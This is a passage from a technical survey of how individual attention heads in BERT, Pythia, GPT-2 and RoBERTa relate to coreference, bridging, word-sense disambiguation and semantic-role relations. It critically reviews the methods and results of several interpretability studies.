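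Clark and colleagues were most impressed by the head's score of 58% on nominals, and suggest that the head may be able to match synonyms. The word-matching rule scores 40%. Even if the head gets all of the same nominals right, it must also find the antecedent for at least 18 of every 60 that the rule misses, or 30%. Repeated words can't explain these, but this isn't evidence of synonym matching, because the four-step rule scores 60% on nominals without using synonyms. A better test would use only nominals that share no word with their antecedents and have another mention of the same number and gender closer than the antecedent, so that simple rules fail.

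The comparison with a separate neural system is also out of date. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), all state-of-the-art coreference systems of recent years fine-tune a pretrained language model on annotated examples. So the strongest systems now available to compare with BERT's head are also language models with many heads and, unlike BERT, were trained on coreference.

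### What the score leaves out

The test only examines mentions with a known antecedent. The passage about Lopez has eleven words, so a graph of strongest links has eleven edges, only three of which affect the score. If "sued" attends to "Lopez" and "said" attends to "bank", the accuracy is still 67%. A head can score well even if most edges in its word graph are unrelated to coreference.

A coreference system has to find the mentions and decide which have an antecedent, but in this test the annotation supplies that information. Clark and colleagues also ignore attention to BERT's separator when they look for the head's strongest link, so the test always takes some word as the head's prediction, even where a large weight on the separator suggests that the relation is absent. A stricter test would keep the separator and include first mentions, and it would count a first mention as correct if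 the separator gets the most weight.

Cutting the documents to 128 tokens probably makes the task easier too. A passage of that length is about a paragraph, so it has few competing mentions and no antecedents from several paragraphs back. The comparison with the simple rules is still fair because they had the same advantage, but the 65% may not hold for longer texts.

Clark and colleagues' general method takes the most-attended word of any kind, and they don't report restricting the candidates to mentions for coreference. If they didn't, the head had a harder task than the three rules, which choose only among mentions. They also don't report using separate data to choose the head, so they seem to have picked the best of 144 heads by its score on the same texts they used to report the result. This can inflate the result, although with thousands of mentions probably not by anything close to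 13 points. Their published code, *attention analysis*, can't settle either question because it covers the analysis of grammar, with a note that the code for coreference will follow "soon".

An earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (2018), did use separate data to choose heads. It introduced a collection of ambiguous gendered pronouns and scored every head of a translation transformer on a development set, a part of the data reserved for such choices. The coreference signal was concentrated in particular heads in the deeper layers, but which heads varied between models. A classifier that combined one feature from each of the 48 heads did better than the single-head method, which suggests that different heads contribute different information about coreference. If the same is true of BERT, the score of its best head understates how much information about coreference its attention contains as a whole.

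None of this shows that BERT uses the head. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) found that a head in a translation model can attend to a pronoun's antecedent without affecting how accurately the model translates the pronoun.

### The confusion score for reflexive pronouns

Accuracy treats a narrow miss like a complete failure. In the passage about Lopez, "it" would fail just the same if "lender" had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.25. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, proposed a graded measure, the confusion score, and applied it to reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Let $a(x)$ be the attention that the reflexive gives to a noun phrase $x$, summed over the words of the phrase and averaged over all the heads in a layer. If $x_1$ is the antecedent and $x_2, \dots, x_n$ are distractors, the layer's confusion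 score is

$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a(x_1)}{a(x_1) + a(x_2) + \dots + a(x_n)}$$

The score is 0 if the distractors get no attention. With one distractor, an even split gives 1, and with two it gives about 1.58. If the antecedent gets 0.3 of the reflexive's attention and a single distractor gets 0.1, the antecedent's share is 75% and the score is 0.42. Attention to other words doesn't count, so the score measures a preference among noun phrases and can be low even if the reflexive hardly attends to any of them.

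Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences for each of eight patterns. The simplest resembles "the lord could comfort the witch by himself". The intended antecedent is always the subject, here "the lord". One distractor may be the object of the verb, and another may stand inside a relative clause, as in "the lord that can hurt the prince". Grammar rules out the noun in the relative clause as an antecedent, whatever its gender. The scores are averages over BERT's 12 layers:

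| Object | Noun in relative clause | Even split | Mean confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| wizard | – | 1 | 1.01 |
| witch | – | 1 | 0.92 |
| – | prince | 1 | 0.99 |
| – | princess | 1 | 0.89 |
| wizard | prince | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| wizard | princess | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| witch | prince | 1.58 | 1.49 |
| witch | princess | 1.58 | 1.39 |

In the three patterns with "wizard" as the object, "himself" could refer to the wizard, so a high score isn't clearly a mistake. In the other five, it can only refer to the lord, so the ideal score is 0. The score of 0.92 means that BERT's attention, averaged over all its heads and layers, barely favours the lord, with a share of about 53% against 47% for the witch.

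Gender, however, has a consistent effect. Swapping "wizard" for "witch" or "prince" for "princess" lowers the score in every pair of patterns. Position can't explain this, because the words stay in the same places. Lin and colleagues fitted a regression to separate the influences and found that a distractor of the wrong gender adds 0.08 to 0.10 less confusion than one of the right gender. A distractor that grammar rules out adds only 0.01 to 0.03 less than one it allows. So attention depends more on whether the gender matches than on whether the grammar permits the link. By contrast, in the psycholinguistic work that inspired the score, grammatically excluded nouns had little effect on how people read reflexives.

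The scores also fall by about 0.03 per layer, so later layers favour the antecedent more. But averaging over heads hides what any single head does. Suppose one of a layer's 12 heads gives the antecedent 0.9 and the distractor nothing, while the other 11 heads give 0.3 to each. The first head alone would have a perfect score of 0, but the layer's score would be 0.84. If the other 11 layers split their attention evenly between the two, the average over all layers would be 0.99. BERT could therefore have an excellent head for reflexives and still produce the results in the table.

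A researcher could compute the confusion score for each head separately, but a low score on these sentences wouldn't be enough to identify a coreference head. The antecedent is always the first noun phrase, so a head that always attended there would score 0 in all eight patterns. The researcher would have to look for a difference between "wizard" and "witch", or add sentences in which the antecedent comes second.

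### Heads that respond to bridging

Bridging connects "the door" to "the house" although they are different things, so matching words or gender helps little. In *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, Pandit and Hou (2021) looked for heads that attend along this relation in the base version of BERT. They used ISNotes, a collection of news articles with 663 annotated bridging expressions, 622 of which have a noun phrase as their antecedent. For each head, they measured how much of the attention from the main word of the bridging expression goes to the main word of its antecedent, and how much goes the other way, leaving out special tokens and adjusting for text length.

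The signal for bridging is strongest in the higher layers. Six heads attend to bridging pairs fairly consistently: 5:1, 9:12, 11:3, 12:2, 12:3 and 12:4 (layer:head). None of these numbers matches the coreference head that Clark and colleagues reported, but the numbers are comparable only if both studies used the same version of BERT. Scoring the same heads on both bridging and coreference would test more directly whether BERT separates the two relations.

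Pandit and Hou grouped the pairs by distance: in the same sentence, one sentence apart, two apart, three to five, and six to ten. BERT's input limit excluded longer distances. The signal weakens as the distance grows, and in the lower layers it fails for distant pairs. They present this as heatmaps, so the rate of decline is hard to state. BERT also received all the sentences in between, so its attention was spread over more words for distant pairs, which may explain part of the decline despite the adjustment for length. The figures for distant pairs also rest on fewer examples, because about 77% of the bridging expressions have an antecedent in the same sentence or one of the two before it.

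The pairs that the six heads capture well tend to be close in meaning, such as "house" and "basement" or "disease" and "infection". The heads give little attention to pairs such as "OPEC" and "pool", or "Delmed" and "consultant", which requires knowing that Delmed is a company. This suggests that the heads respond to related words in general. One could test this by putting two houses in a text and checking whether "the basement" attends to the right one.

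Pandit and Hou added up the six heads' attention for each candidate antecedent and chose the candidate with the largest total. The candidates were the earlier mentions in the same sentence, the two preceding sentences and the first sentence of the article, about 22 per expression. This method chose the right antecedent for 20.15% of 531 expressions. A random choice would be right about 5% of the time, but Pandit and Hou don't report how a rule such as "nearest mention" would do. They also picked the six heads by looking at the collection these expressions came from.

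The whole model did better on the same candidates, finding 31.64% of the antecedents. Pandit and Hou inserted "of" and a blank after the expression, as in "the door of ___", and had BERT score each candidate as a filler. They suggest that the remaining heads, though individually weak, contribute together.

The results aren't fully comparable, because the added "of" gives BERT a cue about the kind of relation. In a harder version of the test, with all earlier mentions as candidates, removing "of" cut accuracy from 26.36% to 12.21%. With "of" but no text beyond the bridging expression, BERT still got 17.20%, so general associations between words account for much of its accuracy there. Distance mattered here too, with BERT finding 29.00% of the antecedents that were in the text it received but only 10.98% of those that weren't. A specialised bridging system of the time reached 50.08% on all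 663 expressions, while the six heads' correct answers make up about 16% of that total.

### Few scores for decoder models

Very few comparable scores exist for decoders, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Clark and colleagues' test on a decoder's heads. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found a similar imbalance in *The Grammar of Transformers*, their review of 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on what transformers learn about syntax. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Coreference, which they group with the grammatical rules for pronouns, has received very little attention.

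Recent work on decoders seldom scores heads against annotated coreference. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five decoders, from GPT-2-XL to Mistral-24B. It measured the probability each model assigned to expressions that refer back to an antecedent, and asked the models comprehension questions about the antecedent. Some of the models resembled people in their sensitivity to distance and to the antecedent's prominence in the text, but less so in their response to distractors with a similar meaning. These results describe the models' behaviour, which many different arrangements of heads could produce.

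Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models, eight of them decoders, in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They ran a model on a pair of words such as "Newton, he", saved the vector at "he", and inserted it into other texts in place of the ordinary vector for "he". The more the model's answers changed, the more information "Newton" had passed on. Male names changed "he" more than "she", and female names changed "she" more than "he". Unlike antecedent accuracy, this measurement is causal, but it applies to a whole layer's vector and doesn't identify a head. The word pairs also lack a sentence in which "he" has to refer to Newton, so the result may reflect matching gender without coreference.

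The closest decoder counterpart to BERT's head is layer 13, head 6 (L13H6) of Qwen3-1.7B. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* gives attention maps for this head on constructed sentences, but no accuracy on annotated text. The maps don't show how often the head would attend to the wrong person in a news article that mentions six people.

The test would need little change. Antecedents come before the mentions that refer back to them, so the causal mask doesn't block any of the links to be scored. The researcher would have to keep the first token from absorbing the attention, and choose the head on one set of documents and score it on another. Current decoders also accept far more than 128 tokens, so the researcher could report accuracy by distance and check whether a head that links "she" to a name in the previous sentence can also link it to a name ten paragraphs earlier.

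## Finding heads that use context to settle word sense

Coreference annotations link a pronoun to earlier words, which shows researchers where a head's attention should go, but word-sense annotations label only the ambiguous word. To get a link they can measure, researchers write sentences that differ in a single cue, such as "It was a marinated lamb" and "It was a friendly lamb". If a decoder's vectors for "lamb" differ between the two, the difference must come from the cue, because everything else up to that point is the same. Researchers can then look for attention from "lamb" to "marinated" in one sentence and to "friendly" in the other.

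The weight on this edge can be the same for both senses. A head could give a weight of 0.6 to both "marinated" and "friendly" and still help distinguish the meat sense from the animal sense, because it copies different information from each word. A large weight therefore shows that the head reads from the cue, but not that it responds to the ambiguity.

In a decoder, the cue also has to come before the ambiguous word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) uses the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The vector for "bank" is the same in both sentences because the cue comes after it. A decoder may therefore separate senses poorly just because the ambiguous word comes early. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) gives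 this as a reason to control for position before comparing decoders with encoders.

In an early study of machine translation, *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) looked at ambiguous German nouns such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue. They measured attention from the English word that the model was producing to the words of the German sentence, and expected the model to attend less to ambiguous nouns and more to their context. Instead, ambiguous nouns received an average weight of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general (taking the highest weight among the heads of each layer). They concluded that the encoder had already put the context into the noun's vector. If so, the heads that settle the sense are the ones that help build that vector, and a researcher has to read the ambiguous word's own row of attention weights to find them.

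### Sentences with known degrees of relatedness

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) identified heads that use context to settle word sense in Pythia, a family of English decoder models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved each model at 154 points during training, so researchers can see when a head acquires its behaviour. Most of the work concerns Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, and Pythia-410M, which has 384.

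Their sentences come from a data set that Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, built around 112 ambiguous words. Each word has four short sentences, two for each of two meanings, and in most cases only one word changes:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

Each word's four sentences form six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses, for a total of 672 pairs. Trott and Bergen asked 77 people, mostly students, to rate how related the two uses of the word were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). The median rating was 4 for pairs with the same sense. For pairs with different senses, it was 0 for homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated (the two kinds of bat), and 2 for polysemes (lamb as animal and as meat).

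To score a model, one takes its vectors $h_a$ and $h_b$ for the ambiguous word in the two sentences of a pair and computes their cosine distance:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a \rVert\,\lVert h_b \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction. If the model separates senses as people do, larger distances should go with lower ratings. A regression gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances predict. Rivière and Trott report an $R^2$ of 0.15 for Pythia-14M and 0.524 for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.64 for human agreement.

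A model could exceed the human figure, because a value like 0.64 describes how well a typical person predicts the group. Trott and Bergen found that one person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's at 0.79, which gives 0.62 when squared. Two dictionary labels (same sense or not, homonym or polyseme) do slightly better, predicting the average ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.66. BERT and ELMo (an older non-transformer model) together reached 0.37 in 2021. Pythia-14M's 0.15 is well below all of these, so any contribution its heads make is to a model that separates senses badly.

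### Heads whose attention rises with performance

Rivière and Trott measured each head's attention from the ambiguous word to the cue throughout training, and checked whether it changed when $R^2$ did. In both models, $R^2$ rose sharply early in training, and a few heads attended more to the cue at the same time. Changes in certain heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in how much performance changed. In Pythia-14M, the best candidates were heads 1 and 2 in layer 3, labelled (3,1) and (3,2).

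Comparing changes is better than comparing levels, because almost everything a model does improves during training and any two rising curves correlate. But if a head's behavior and the model's performance each change sharply once, in the same stretch of training, the changes will still correlate highly across a handful of checkpoints, whether or not the head is related to the performance.

### Three stress tests

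In RAW-C, the cue usually comes right before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would give "marinated" a high weight regardless of its meaning. Rivière and Trott ran three tests to see whether the candidate heads do more than this.

The first test subtracted each head's average attention to the previous word from its attention to the cue. If a head's attention from "lamb" to "marinated" is 0.6 and its average attention to the previous word is 0.4, its advantage is 0.2. The second test put a phrase between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the third, the cue was instead a verb that settles the meaning of a noun ("He swung the bat") or a noun that settles the meaning of a verb ("The promise was broken").

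The table gives the heads that passed, with the layer first. For Pythia-410M it lists the ones that Rivière and Trott name as examples.

| Test | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the cue than to previous words in general | (3,1) for part of training, (3,2) | 11 heads, including (1,11), (1,14), (6,5), (23,8) |
| Phrase inserted before the noun | (3,1) | (1,7), (1,14), (6,4), (24,8) and others |
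| Cue is a verb or a noun | none for both | (1,7), (1,14), (4,7), (6,10) |

No head in the fully trained Pythia-14M passes both of the first two tests. Layer 3, head 2 attends more to the cue than to previous words in general, but in "friendly sort of lamb" it attends mainly to "of". Layer 3, head 1 attends to "friendly" despite the inserted phrase, but by the end of training its attention to cues is no longer clearly stronger than its attention to previous words in general. Head 2 may attend to the previous word more strongly from nouns than from other words. That would explain why it passes the subtraction test, where the average includes words like "saw" and "a", but fails the insertion test.

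In the third test, almost entirely different heads of Pythia-14M attended to verb cues and noun cues, and most were in layer 6. Head 1 may have attended to noun cues temporarily around step 1,000, but otherwise the original candidates attended little to either kind of cue. This test changes more than the cue's part of speech. In "swung the bat" and "promise was broken", a word separates the cue from its target, and in the second example the target is a verb. A head could fail because of any of these differences.

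Pythia-410M did much better. Layer 1, head 14 is the only head that Rivière and Trott name in all three tests. Others had a clear preference for one kind of cue: layer 6, head 5 and layer 23, head 11 favoured nouns, while layer 4, head 4 and layer 11, head 2 favoured verbs. To rank all 384 heads, Rivière and Trott standardised five measures and averaged them:

- how closely changes in the head's attention followed changes in $R^2$
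- its advantage over previous-word attention
- its attention to cues across the inserted phrase
- its attention to noun cues
- its attention to verb cues

Layer 1, head 14 ranked first, followed by (4,7), (1,3), (2,3), (6,10) and (1,13). Because the index is an average, a head can rank high by scoring very well on some components and only moderately on the rest.

Three of the six heads are in layer 1, where the input vectors contain no context yet. The score that such a head computes for "friendly" and "lamb" therefore depends only on those two words and how far apart they are. The head may have learned that "lamb" goes with words like "friendly", or that nouns go with adjectives, but it can't use the rest of the sentence to detect that the meaning of "lamb" is in doubt.

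### Disabling the heads

To test whether the models depend on these heads, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. The attention scores then no longer reflect which words are in the text, but the heads still pass information through their value and output matrices. In a second version, they reset the query and key matrices to their values after the first training step. As controls, they disabled other heads in the same layer (heads 3 and 4 of layer 3 in Pythia-14M).

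The effect was clear in Pythia-14M. Averaged over training, zeroing the candidates lowered $R^2$ in layer 3 by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, or 21% of the intact model's score. With the reset matrices, the difference was 0.05, or 33%.

Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training and disabling head 2 did more harm later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". By the last checkpoints, disabling head 2 alone lowered the score in layer 3 nearly as much as disabling both. But head 2 is the one that attended to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb". So the finished model seems to separate these senses mainly by attending to whatever word comes directly before the noun, which works on RAW-C because the cue is usually there. If this explanation is right, disabling head 2 should make little difference to "friendly sort of lamb". Rivière and Trott could test only the original sentences,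 because nobody has collected the relatedness ratings needed to check this on the modified ones.

The damage was also largest in the layer that contains the disabled heads. It was smaller in layer 6, the last layer, so later heads may bring in the cue in another way.

Pythia-410M has the more convincing attention patterns but the weaker causal evidence. Disabling its top six heads had an effect about thirty times smaller. Averaged over all layers, $R^2$ fell by 0.001 more than with the controls. The effect was mostly in the first 12 layers and was absent in layer 24, where the intact model scores best. Rivière and Trott suspect redundancy, since the model has 16 times as many heads and more of them could serve the same function. The results are consistent with that, but also with the six heads having little to do with settling senses.

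Cosine distance may understate the effect they measured. Scott and colleagues studied three other decoders, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B, and found that the vectors for an ambiguous word's two meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer again in the late ones. Yet the next-word predictions for the two meanings differ most in the final layers. When they inserted a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, the predictions changed to match. Late vectors can therefore carry a distinction that cosine distance understates. This is only partly a concern for layer 24, the last layer of Pythia-410M, because $R^2$ stays the same if all distances shrink in proportion, and that layer fit human ratings best. Testing whether disabling the heads changes what the model predicts after "marinated lamb" would avoid the problem.

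### Other training runs of the same model

A head found in one model might be an accident of its starting weights. Rivière and Trott repeated the search for candidate heads in nine more training runs of Pythia-14M. Performance rose at similar points in all of them, and the largest changes in attention to the cue always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

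The replication is stronger than Rivière and Trott suggest, because the runs differed in more than their starting weights. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who produced the runs for *PolyPythias*, also varied how they shuffled and packed the text into batches, whereas Rivière and Trott describe the runs as training on the same sequence of text. The timing held despite both changes. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat the stress tests or the ablations, so it is unknown whether the other runs also have one head that follows position and another that follows the cue.

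The regular timing also doesn't tie these heads to word sense in particular, because much else develops at that stage. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models start to give non-random answers to multiple-choice questions around step 1,000, after training on about 2 billion tokens. Probes for coreference, parts of speech and five other linguistic tasks start to improve at about the same point. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several other kinds of head, such as those that copy a name from earlier in the text, also emerge at similar token counts in Pythia models of different sizes.

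Heads that attend to the previous word are the closest match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked them in nine runs of each of four Pythia models, using ordinary stories instead of ambiguous words. They emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, and in Pythia-14M they tended to be in layer 3 or 4. The heads that attend to cues emerged in the same layers at almost the same steps, and the simplest explanation is that the two searches often found the same heads. One could check this by taking the most attentive head from each run and putting "sort of" before the noun.

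### Word sense or modifiers in general?

A head that finds the cue wherever it appears, as layer 1, head 14 of Pythia-410M seems to, could still be one that links any noun to its modifier. "Marinated" can also modify "pork", which can only mean meat. Rivière and Trott didn't compare "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", and they name this as an open question. If the head gives "marinated" the same weight in both phrases, it isn't specialised for ambiguity.

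One of their own results suggests that the heads may handle modifiers in general. They compared the probability that Pythia-14M gives to a phrase in its normal order, such as "wooden beam", with the probability it gives to the reverse, "beam wooden". The preference for the normal order jumped at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and across the runs it predicted $R^2$ much better than the training step alone did. So the model learned to separate senses at about the same time as it learned how adjectives and nouns combine, and the same heads could be responsible for both.

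The ablations can't show whether the head is a word sense head or a general modifier head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that disabling a head may show that it is important without showing what it does. A general modifier head would carry information from "marinated" to "lamb" and "pork" alike, and disabling it would also make the two senses of "lamb" harder to tell apart. Calling it a word sense head would be wrong, even though Pythia-14M would be using it to settle word sense.

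*Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) compared encoder attention for ambiguous nouns and for nouns in general. Ambiguous nouns attended less to themselves, and so more to their context. From the second layer on, their attention was also concentrated on fewer words. This suggests that an encoder can treat ambiguous nouns differently, but the nouns appeared in different sentences and may have differed in other ways, such as how common they are. Tang and colleagues also averaged over all the heads in a layer and didn't check whether the extra attention went to the cue to the noun's sense, so the result doesn't identify a head.

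Made-up words would allow a closer match. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of unrelated words, such as "marmelade" and "structure" into "structalade". The models' internal vectors separated the two meanings according to context. In some versions, Regneri and colleagues replaced only half of the occurrences, so the same model also learned the unambiguous "marmelade" from the same kinds of sentences. One could run such a model on a recipe sentence with each word and compare how much attention each head gives to the cue. A head that responds to ambiguity should attend to the cue more from "structalade" than from "marmelade", while a general modifier head should attend to it equally from both. The made-up words split into several tokens, so the comparison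 would need real words of similar length and frequency.

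## Finding heads for semantic roles and other relations between words

For coreference, a head only has to link the right two words, but semantic roles also have labels. In "The bears invaded Sicily", a head that attends from "invaded" to "bears" and "Sicily" with a weight of 0.4 each links the verb to both participants, but its weights don't distinguish the invader from the invaded.

A combination of heads may still pick out a semantic role when no single head does. In "The bears invaded Sicily yesterday", for example, one head might give 0.4 of its attention to "bears", 0.4 to "yesterday" and 0.05 to "Sicily", while another gives 0.4 to "bears", 0.4 to "Sicily" and 0.05 to "yesterday". Neither head alone identifies "bears" as the agent, because each gives another word the same weight. Adding their weights does identify it, since "bears" gets 0.80 and the other two words get 0.45 each.

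### A probe over all heads

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues listed the weights that every head gives to one ordered pair of words. They called this list, which has 144 numbers for the base version of BERT, the "model-wide attention vector". A linear classifier could use it to tell whether two words stood in a grammatical dependency 85.8% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. For pairs that did, it identified the type of dependency, out of 30 types, 71.9% of the time.

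The attention-only probe that Clark and colleagues built for grammar has two coefficients per head, one for each direction of attention, and uses them to pick each word's governor. To predict which relation $r$ holds between two given words $i$ and $j$, a probe needs a separate set of coefficients for each relation:

$$p(r \mid i,j) \propto \exp\Big(b_r + \sum_k \big(w_{rk}\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_{rk}\,\alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

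The constant $b_r$ lets the probe favour common relations. Training adjusts only the coefficients and constants, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Combining BERT's heads identifies a word's governor much more accurately than using any one head. The best single head found the right governor for 34.5% of words, and a probe that used only the attention weights of all the heads found it for 61%. But a small network that received only the two words and the distance between them reached 58%, so 61% isn't strong evidence by itself that attention encodes the relation. A version of the probe that also received the words reached 77%. It could, for instance, rely on the head for articles when one of the words was "the". This version is a better comparison with the small network, and its 19-point lead is harder to explain without attention.

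### Roles in Abstract Meaning Representation

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph, with concepts as nodes and labelled relations as edges. The graph for "The bears invaded Sicily" has a node for invading, with an edge labelled ARG0 to the bears and one labelled ARG1 to Sicily. ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the thing acted on. "The bears' invasion of Sicily" and "the invasion of Sicily by the bears" have the same graph, so a head that tracked its edges would have to link invading to the bears and to Sicily whatever the grammatical construction.

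Charpentier, Cugliari and Guille (2024), in *Exploring Semantics in Pretrained Language Model Attention*, tested whether the attention of RoBERTa and GPT-2 reveals these labels. They used 59,255 English sentences with hand-made graphs and an automatic alignment between nodes and words. They kept an edge only if each end matched one node, one word and one token. This filter probably removes many names. "Sicily" corresponds to three nodes (a place, its name and the spelling of the name), so the filter would drop the edge from "invaded" to "Sicily".

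They added random pairs of words with no edge between them as a "no relation" class, dropped a few labels such as coordination, and merged the rarest remaining ones into "other". That left 375,335 pairs in 18 classes for RoBERTa.

The probe's inputs were the heads' attention scores before the softmax. RoBERTa has 288 scores per pair, because each of its 144 heads has a score in both directions. GPT-2 has 144, because its causal mask leaves only one direction. In a third condition, Charpentier and colleagues altered GPT-2's code to output the scores that the mask normally blocks, and gave the probe those scores as well.

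Balanced accuracy is the fraction of pairs in each class that the probe labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Random guessing among 18 classes scores about 0.056. The probe reached 0.62 for RoBERTa, 0.44 for GPT-2 and 0.56 for GPT-2 with the blocked scores. The next table gives F1 for selected relations. F1 is high only if the probe finds most pairs in a class and is usually right when it uses that label.

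| Relation | Share of pairs | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with blocked scores | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0 (agent) | 16% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ARG1 (thing acted on) | 33% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Time | 3% | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Modifier | 12% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Quantity | 1% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| No relation | 17% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Location | 1% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| ARG2 | 8% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
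| Condition | 1% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Topic | 1% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ARG4 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ARG3 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

ARG3 and ARG4 may do badly because their meaning depends on the verb. They can stand for a price, an instrument, a reason or a place.

The low F1 scores for topic and condition understate how well the probe detects these relations. The probe finds most topic pairs but also labels many other pairs as topic. If it found 60% of topic pairs and wrongly labeled 5% of all other pairs as topic, its F1 would be about 0.18, because topic pairs are so rare that most of its topic labels would be wrong. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though, since quantity is about as rare and scores 0.60.

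### What else the probe could be using

Charpentier and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the distance between the words. Quantities and modifiers are usually next to their noun, and several heads in models like these attend mostly to the previous or next word, so their scores reveal distance. Agents also tend to come before the verb in English, and things acted on after it. For RoBERTa, the probe receives the scores from the edge's source to its target separately from those in the other direction, so it can use which word the annotation marks as the source. Combined with word order, this would make it much easier to separate ARG0 from ARG1.

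Scores before the softmax also contain information that the model's attention doesn't use. Adding 5 to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If a head's scores all rise by the same amount when the attending word is a verb, this doesn't affect where the head attends, but the probe can use it to detect verbs.

The problem is more serious for the scores that GPT-2's mask blocks. These scores never affect its output in training or in use, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.56 is not evidence of what GPT-2's heads do. Charpentier and colleagues treat the rise as confirmation that masked attention makes semantic relations harder to detect. A simpler explanation is that the probe got 144 more numbers computed from the same two word vectors, and perhaps also learned which word was the source. RoBERTa's lead over GPT-2 may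 partly have the same cause.

### Reading heads off the coefficients

If head $k$'s score rises by 1, the log of the ratio of relation $a$'s probability to relation $b$'s rises by $w_{ak} - w_{bk}$. Charpentier and colleagues used these weight differences to look for important heads in RoBERTa. When head 3 in layer 4, head 1 in layer 6 or head 2 in layer 3 has a higher score from an edge's target to its source, "no relation" becomes more likely compared with every other class. When head 5 in layer 8 or head 3 in layer 9 has a higher score from source to target, "no relation" becomes less likely compared with every other class. They conclude that these heads specialise in detecting whether a relation is present.

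That conclusion is too strong. The pattern for the first three heads only requires "no relation" to have the largest of 18 coefficients. If the coefficients were in random order, this would happen for one input in 18, or about 16 of the 288, and the opposite pattern would be just as common. The size of the differences would be better evidence than their sign.

They also counted which heads contribute most to separating each pair of relations. Layer 6, in the direction from target to source, held 13% of the top three places. An even spread over 12 layers and two directions would give it about 4%, so the middle layers seem to matter more. Coefficients are less reliable for individual heads. A head with small scores needs a large coefficient to have the same effect, and if two heads have nearly identical scores, the probe can divide the coefficient between them almost arbitrarily.

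### Attention weights compared with layer outputs

*Attention Understands Semantic Relations* (Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov et al., 2022) ran a larger test on BERT, with 95 relations from the database Wikidata. Each sentence had to contain a word for the relation, such as "capital" in "Moscow is the capital of Russia". The relation word and the two words it connects form six ordered pairs, which gives 864 attention weights per example across BERT's 144 heads. A linear probe on these weights identified the relation with an average F1 of 0.863, compared with 0.018 for a BERT with random parameters.

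The attention probe scored 0.863, while probes on the outputs of BERT's layers scored above 0.99. Its shortfall from a perfect score is therefore at least 13 times as large, although Chizhikova and colleagues call attention "nearly as expressive" as those outputs in their abstract. But a layer's output vector for "capital" probably reveals the word itself, which is almost the name of the relation. Attention weights contain no such direct label, so 0.863 is more impressive than the comparison makes it seem.

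These scores assume that someone has already picked out the three words. When the probes had to find them in raw text, the best overall F1 was 0.31. F1 fell from 0.46 for sentences of under ten tokens, which yielded about 20 candidate triples on average, to 0.01 for sentences of 70 to 100 tokens, which yielded about 17,600. A probe that labels given pairs well may therefore be nearly useless for building a word graph from raw text.

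Chizhikova and colleagues found no heads that were specific to one relation. The probe's coefficients were somewhat similar for relations with similar meanings, such as father, mother and spouse, and the probe often confused writers, composers and screenwriters. This looks more like many heads each responding to several relations than one head per relation.

### Single heads that follow roles

An early search for single heads used FrameNet, a database that describes types of event and their participants, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a commercial transaction. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) selected 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens. The linked words were at least two tokens apart, so attention to the neighbouring word couldn't explain the result. For each head, they took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each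 sentence and averaged it over the sentences.

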